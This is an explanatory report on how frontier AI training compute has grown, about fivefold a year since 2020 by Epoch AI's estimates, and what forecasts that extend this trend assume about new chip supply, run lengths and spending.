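# Training compute trends and what AI forecasts assume about the supply of new chips

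## What training compute is, and how installed chips differ from new supply

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one artificial intelligence model. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text cut into short pieces (tokens), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so developers have kept using more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

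Many forecasters of AI progress extend that growth for several more years. The growth has depended on developers getting more and better chips, so these forecasters also assume something about future chip supply. Working out exactly what they assume requires a few units, a way to convert chips into training compute, and a distinction between chips already running and chips that factories have yet to deliver.

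### Operations and chips

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the methods behind a database of notable models, counts that step as two FLOP to match how chipmakers usually quote performance.

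An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do many such operations in parallel. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips.

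Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is of little use. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which weight each chip by its computing power relative to one H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit covers only peak arithmetic and doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect how fast a real training run goes.

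The "8-bit" in that definition refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, so a chip has a different peak speed for each number format. The familiar figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100 is its 16-bit speed. Multiplying a stock in H100e by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore turns an 8-bit measure into a 16-bit figure. This is good enough for rough work but can mislead in close comparisons between chip types.

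### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish the compute behind their models, and outsiders have to work it out. The first method counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations needed to process one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the signal on each connection by a parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This requires two sets of gradients for each layer, one for the parameters and one for the layer's inputs, and each set takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to about six. If training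 repeats the data, each repetition counts again. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only the active ones count.

The rule is approximate and can overestimate the compute used to train small models. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer for the original transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend, and got about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, since looking up a table entry takes no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The error shrinks in far larger models because such tables usually make up a much smaller share of the parameters.

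The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because no job splits perfectly into parallel parts. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. It prefers the first method when the details are available, since the second usually involves guessing utilization.

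A developer that trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the combined peak is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the run achieves 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for about 7.8 million seconds. By the first formula, this is enough compute to train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization and 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50%.

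These numbers are close to those of a real run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Rounding the chip's speed also makes little difference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. It assumes a lower utilization, 15–35%, because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips. It assumes even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. That stage consists largely of running the model, which chips do less efficiently than training it. A developer that does more of its training this way therefore gets fewer FLOP from the same chips in the same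 number of days.

When neither method works, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates cannot serve as evidence of how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI also gives each record a 90% confidence band, which spans a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the next group, and about 31 for those it labels speculative. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration.

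### Final runs, experiments and inference

The run in the example is a final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Developers also use compute for experiments, including smaller runs that test ideas, failed attempts, and models they never release. The third use is inference, which means running a trained model, either to serve users or for research.

The final run is the most visible of these but takes a small part of the money. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Final runs for released models took roughly $500 million, which Denain and Wu put at 9.6% of R&D compute spending. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public,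 they found shares of 22.6% and 12.3%. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates for each have wide error bars. The final run's share of the FLOP performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

The split between R&D and inference varies by year and company. OpenAI's compute was divided about equally between the two in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute to R&D in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's stock-market filing shows $8.95 billion spent on compute, of which at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal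 use. The outlet estimated part of that split, and "internal use" includes inference by Anthropic's own staff, so the 66% covers more than training and experiments.

The same filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A developer with shared compute that cannot get more chips can still enlarge its next training run by running fewer experiments or slowing service for its users.

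### Algorithmic progress, effective compute and time horizon

Compute is only one route to better models. Another is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain may come from better training data.

Effective compute combines the two routes by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods. If new methods cut the compute required for a given capability to a third, the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, measured against the old methods. This calculation assumes the gain is the same for small and large runs, but Epoch AI warns that some innovations help much more at large scale.

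Both concepts assume some way of measuring capability, and many forecasters use the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself works on them.

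### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the AI chips in operation at a given time. New supply is a flow, the computing power of the chips added over a given period. The difference is like that between the cars on a country's roads and the cars sold there in a year. If chip factories closed, new supply would fall to zero, but the installed chips would keep running.

New chips join the installed stock only after buyers install them, which takes some time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at that date, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Because of this delay, the installed stock would keep growing for some months if deliveries ended tomorrow, as data centres switched on chips they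 had already received.

The stock of installed chips can grow by a steady percentage each year while new supply keeps rising. If new supply stays flat, the stock grows by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The stock grows somewhat faster if spending, rather than supply, stays flat, because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI expects that flat spending could enlarge the stock for years. If new supply falls to zero, the stock stops growing and then slowly declines as chips fail.

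Trends in training compute are percentage growth rates, so extending one requires an assumption about chip supply. A forecaster who extends fivefold annual growth assumes that next year's largest run will use five times the compute of this year's. For a while, developers could manage that without more chips, by training for longer or by giving the final run a bigger share of the chips they have. Neither can go on for long at that rate. With longer training alone, a run that takes three months now would take fifteen months after one fivefold increase and more than six years after two. Once these options run out, the stock of chips has to keep growing, which requires new supply every year.

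Training runs can also grow more slowly than the stock of installed chips. When Epoch AI examined why GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, it observed that data-centre construction had continued while the growth of training runs slowed, which left developers with more compute relative to the size of their runs. Developers in that position can scale up their runs again before they need more chips.

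A supply stop is the scenario in which new supply falls to zero while the installed stock keeps running. The 100,000 H100s of the example would deliver another 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days for as long as they worked. That is enough each year for about four models of that size, one larger model, or many experiments. Epoch AI similarly notes that if chip purchases slow, companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Experiments also lead to better methods, so algorithmic progress might continue, and with it the growth of effective compute. The remaining questions are how large training runs could still become after a supply stop, how quickly methods would still improve, and how far the forecast dates would move.

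## How fast frontier training compute has grown, and how well that is known

Epoch AI gets the fivefold rate by fitting a line to its estimates for individual models. The plot shows the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. If the line rises by 0.7 powers of ten a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year. The slope depends on which models the analyst counts and when the line starts. Since 2018, analysts making different choices have arrived at rates from about twofold to about tenfold a year.

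### From tenfold to fivefold

The first well-known estimate of growth in training compute was also the highest. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually cited as "AI and Compute", covered relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware used, usually assuming 33% utilization. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind published in 2017. It summarised this as roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months. It later estimated a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012.

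OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. In July 2018, Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that growth had slowed, with the largest run doubling less than once between 2018 and 2021 after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, which by the post's estimate would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

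That finding depended partly on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate, based on a DeepMind blog post, was 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. The 2021 post used DeepMind's later journal paper and got 2 × 10²³. A commenter then pointed out a confusion between chips and boards, which lowered the estimate to 6 × 10²². Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10²³. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 40, though both came from careful reading of public documents.

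The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the end point of OpenAI's line, has changed even more. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI's table gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times less. The difference may come from what each counts as training, since most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulated games that produced its training data. If Epoch AI's figure is right, the largest run in its table between AlexNet and the end of 2017 is Google's translation system GNMT, which used about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. Over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, that is 6.6-fold growth a year.

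Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used a broader sample in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They counted "notable" models, roughly those that advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically or reached many users. From 98 such models, they found that training compute grew 4.4 times a year between 2010 and 2022, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.3. Their three eras were the period before 2010, the deep-learning years after it, and a separate class of large-scale models from about 2016. They found much slower growth in that last class, 2.3 times a year. Their dataset has since grown into the database described in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

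The rate for notable models has held up well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in May 2024, repeated the analysis with 333 estimates and found growth of 4.1 times a year. The rate was 4.4 for models released after the 2022 paper, but there were so few of them that the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. The rate for large-scale models was too low to predict GPT-4's compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and growth of 2.3 times a year from there gives about 3 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about seven times higher. OpenAI's rate of tenfold growth a year gives 2 × 10²⁶, well above that estimate.

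Epoch AI now publishes two main growth rates for training compute. For notable models since 2010, its headline figure is 4.4 times a year, although its regression on the same page, which uses 428 models up to September 2025, gives 4.7 (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2). For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates growth of 5 times a year (90% interval 4 to 6), based on the five largest models at each date, and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

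### Which models and which years

The 2024 report also shows how much the slope depends on the selection. Epoch AI fitted lines to different parts of one database:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, all fields | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 (2.7–3.8) |
| Notable models, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
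| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
| Ten largest, with those systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |

The notable models vary widely in training compute. In the summer of 2025 they included a weather model trained with about 10²² FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, which used about 50,000 times as much. A trend line fitted to them describes the middle of the field. In Epoch AI's latest regression, release date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

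Training compute for language models rose steeply because they started late. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, when an image-recognition model published a month earlier had used almost 500 times as much. Two years later GPT-3 was the largest model in any field. Growth that fast could last only while language models were catching up, and Epoch AI finds that it slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, so the current headline rate is measured from 2020. The same kind of fit starting in 2017 would be far steeper, and extending it would repeat the mistake of 2018.

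Growth in training compute slowed around 2018 among the largest models of all kinds. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters. Any cutoff between the top five and the top 20 models gives a long-run growth rate between 5.2 and 5.4 times per year.

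Record-setting models alone are a poor sample for estimating growth because there are few of them and the record rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, no model surpassed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 with seven times the compute. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, released in July 2025, the record grew about 4.2-fold a year. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models up to 2024, the estimate is 10.9-fold a year, but with an interval of 4 to 63.

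These differences in annual growth compound into large differences in a forecast. Someone fitting the data in mid-2020 could have found that compute was growing by a factor of 3.2 or 6.9 a year, depending on whether they counted notable models or the ten largest. Starting from GPT-3, the lower rate predicts a largest run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of Grok 4, and the higher rate predicts about 6 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about four times the lower prediction and a twelfth of the higher one.

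The intervals in the table reflect scatter among the models and are calculated as if the underlying estimates were unbiased. Over a long period, an error in a single estimate has little effect on the measured growth rate. If the figure for Grok 4 is too high or too low by a factor of 3, the record has still grown by between 3.4 and 5.3 times a year since GPT-3. Over one year, the same error would make a true fivefold rise look like a rise of 1.7 or 15 times. Recent growth is therefore much harder to measure than the trend since 2020, even when every large developer publishes enough information for an estimate.

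### The gap after Grok 4

Developers have not published that much lately. Epoch AI's summary of its key findings, in a version from September 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Parts of that summary are out of date: it lists a data centre of about 700,000 H100e as the largest known, while Epoch AI's dashboard lists one of 1.5 million. But the dashboard lists no training run larger than Grok 4's. The table that includes Grok 4 ends in September 2025 and has no entry for GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025.

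Neither the summary nor the dashboard gives a training compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which topped Epoch AI's capabilities index that November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The published estimates for individual models are therefore consistent with a largest run, as of November 2026, of anywhere from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if no developer had gone beyond Grok 4, to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4.

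GPT-5 is a reason to take the lower possibility seriously. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI did not give a figure for GPT-5 with this comparison.

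Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then improves its behaviour and reasoning. Until 2024, most language models got about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

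OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably enlarge the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and training compute to return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

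The largest models are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. The fivefold trend may therefore not apply to the models that people regard as the frontier.

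In autumn 2025, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told the news site Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, he said, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 for all its work. Grok 4 had already used half that much compute. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025. Reaching it in 2027 instead would mean that growth after Grok 4 had slowed to at most about 1.6 times a year. This comparison is loose, because his forecast was for pre-training alone and the figure for Grok 4 covers the whole run.

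Even with full disclosure, analysts would have to agree on what to count. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it. As with AlphaGo Zero's simulated games, the answer could change the estimate severalfold.

### Electric power as a substitute

Without figures for individual training runs, analysts can look at a developer's total computing power. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its total data-centre power over several years. Its year-end figures are 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and, by its own estimate, 1.9 GW for 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year.

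Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contains Nvidia's models in the proportions Nvidia sold about one quarter earlier. It then calculates how many chips the added power can run. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a gigawatt supports about 690,000 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100e. As OpenAI added newer chips, its computing power therefore grew faster than its electricity use.

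Some of the uncertainty comes from rounding. The initial 0.2 GW could be between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, so the true growth in 2024 could be between 2.2 and 4.3 times. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for computing. Its 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

A second calculation starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well above the power model's 384,000, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the power model's estimate. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 3.2-fold during 2025 according to the spending model, compared with 4.5-fold according to the power model. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed the power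 figures directly, whereas the spending model infers year-end levels from annual totals.

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. Epoch AI's central estimates of its compute rise from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, a 5.7-fold increase. But the first figure comes from reported spending, and the second mainly from a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between the two years.

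Spending figures suggest that compute kept growing rapidly in 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Computing power may have grown faster than spending as chips improved, though higher rental prices can offset some of that gain.

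None of this is enough to determine the size of a training run, which also depends on what share of the chips the developer uses, for how long, and at what utilization. If those stay the same, runs grow as fast as the developer's computing power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's fourfold growth is close to the trend of four to five times a year in training runs, but the two rates can differ. During 2025 OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled, but GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

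The power figures give a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. All of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI could not have come close to that in practice, since about half its compute was serving users and experiments needed much of the rest. It would also have had to link data centres in different places, which makes training less efficient. Training GPT-4.5 took about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 could have supplied in 90 days. The same share of its chips at the end of 2025 would allow a run of a little under 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Grok 4. OpenAI therefore had enough chips to set a new record in early 2026.

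## What the growth is made of

Training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips, longer runs or higher utilization. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to each of these except utilization, using models that ranked among the ten largest at release since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Run length | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 33% |
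| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so their shares of the growth are calculated from logarithms. Together, their rates give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for frontier models over the same period. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. It knows the chip count for some models and the run length for others, so each rate is estimated from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2. The two figures agree partly because Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their chip counts and run lengths.

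Utilization, the fourth factor, seems to have mattered little. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and among them utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval that includes no growth. Utilization also can't exceed 100%, so a developer whose chips run at 40% of their peak could get at most 2.5 times as much out of them.

### More chips and faster chips

The number of chips is the largest factor in the growth, and its share rises to 48% among the five largest models. In *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman compares an image-recognition model that Google trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 16,384 H100s in 2024. That is growth of about 1.5 times a year. Using GPT-4.5 as the end point, with an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, gives a rate of 1.6 to 1.8 times a year.

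Chips have become faster partly because they do more operations per watt and partly because developers have moved to lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI estimates a 12-fold gain from efficiency and an 8-fold gain from lower precision over ten years, or roughly 1.3-fold and 1.2-fold a year. Power per chip rose by only a few percent a year, so nearly all of the combined 96-fold gain made chips faster. That is a gain of about 1.6 times a year, compared with 1.41 in the table, but the table's figure rises to 1.6 when Epoch AI starts the fit in 2017 instead of 2018.

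The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips also grew about 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Arithmetic speed has therefore grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply data, which makes high utilization harder to reach with each generation.

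### Why runs stop getting longer

Run length is the only large factor that developers can increase without new chips. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. The share since 2020 is probably smaller, because 1.4-fold annual growth accounts for only about a fifth of a fivefold annual rise in compute on a logarithmic scale.

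This can't go on indefinitely, because a very long run loses to one that starts later. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. An early start gives more training time, but commits the developer to older chips and older methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. If the run starts L years before the deadline, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then the effective compute of the run is proportional to

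L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the training time and the second is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. Their product is highest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI's later estimate uses growth of 1.35 times a year in chip performance per dollar and 3 times a year in algorithmic progress, which together make each dollar about 4.05 times as effective every year. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so the best run length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Waiting a month to start improves chips and methods by about 12%. This benefits a developer planning a 20-month run, who loses only 5% of the training time, but not one planning a five-month run, who loses 20%.

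Better algorithms are the main reason to wait. In the 2022 version, which used older and lower growth rates, chip progress alone would have allowed runs of 3.6 years, and adding algorithmic progress cut this to 1.2 years. With the newer inputs, the best run length is 8.6 months, and it would rise only to about 11 months if chips stopped improving but algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

Rising budgets could also make waiting worthwhile, since a developer that starts later has more money to spend. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 6.5 months with this effect included, for a developer that can't change its hardware during the run. A developer that can add chips partway through doesn't need to wait for the money, and they calculated a limit of 10.2 months for that case in a May 2026 addition. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because it thinks developers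 can add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

Nine months is a soft limit. With the same inputs, a run of six or twelve months gives about 94% of the effective compute of the best run, an 18-month run gives 70%, and a two-year run gives less than half. The growth rates are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Some evidence suggests that developers don't reason this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 project by students working with Epoch AI researchers, tested the formula on 95 past runs. The average run used a GPU model that was about two and a half years old and cost roughly twice as much per operation as the best available. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better chips would be unlikely to choose such old ones. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so postponing a three-month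 run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. And developers still own their chips when a run ends, whereas the formula counts the chips' full price as part of the cost of a single model.

The project concluded with over 95% confidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths. The formula's upper bounds mostly held, though. The longest run in the data took six months, which exceeded only the tightest bound, which was 5.4 months at the time. In a comment on the project, an Epoch AI researcher said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of around a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. His view seems the safer one, because developers have commercial reasons to stop well before two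 years even if nobody calculates an optimal length.

If Epoch AI's trend continues, frontier training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on the assumed length of current runs. The same comment used 90 days as the typical length of recent large runs and had it growing 30% a year, which gives nine-month runs only by the end of the decade.

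### Growth after the limit

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* shows that part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs. For 19 frontier language models with known run lengths, Epoch AI divided training compute by duration to get the speed of the hardware, then calculated how much compute that hardware could have supplied in one year. Actual training compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), while the compute of the hypothetical one-year runs grew 3.2-fold (2.3 to 4.3). If both trends continue, actual runs will last a year by March 2029, according to Epoch AI's central estimate (February 2028 to November 2030). If developers accepted three-year runs, they would reach that length in 2031.

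Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only as fast as the hardware behind it. Over three years, growth of 4.8 times a year multiplies compute by about 110, and growth of 3.2 times a year multiplies it by about 33. Even 3.2 may be too high, because it is based on few models and the data are widely scattered. Elsewhere on the same page, Epoch AI says that computing power in frontier runs grows 2.4 times a year. That rate matches the product of the growth rates for chip numbers and chip speed in the first table, and would multiply compute by only 14 in three years.

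Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But chips are an imperfect substitute for time, because the more of them share a run, the more data they have to exchange every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that with present technology and a three-month limit, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. That threshold is 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, and allowing longer runs would raise it.

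### What the money buys

This growth can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. Estimates of training cost usually count hardware costs only for the part of the hardware's working life that a run uses. On that basis, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Servers made up another 15–22% of the total, the links between them 9–13%, and energy 2–6%.

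Costs have risen faster lately, and Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. Its earlier cost table lists about $2 million of compute for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for Grok 4, in 2023 dollars. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, cost rose 250-fold, or about threefold a year. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold over the same period, so the compute bought per dollar rose roughly 6.5-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year.

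Epoch AI measured that gain more directly, from sales and prices of 24 chip types. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before, after inflation (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). Multiplying this by the 3.5-fold growth in costs gives 5.2, close to the fivefold trend in compute. The comparison is rough because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip price data in 2023, but it implies that spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest.

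Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was going to H100s and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Between early 2023 and late 2025, average performance per dollar across all chips sold rose 2.5-fold, while the H100's rose only about 25%, as its price fell. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from developers buying newer chips.

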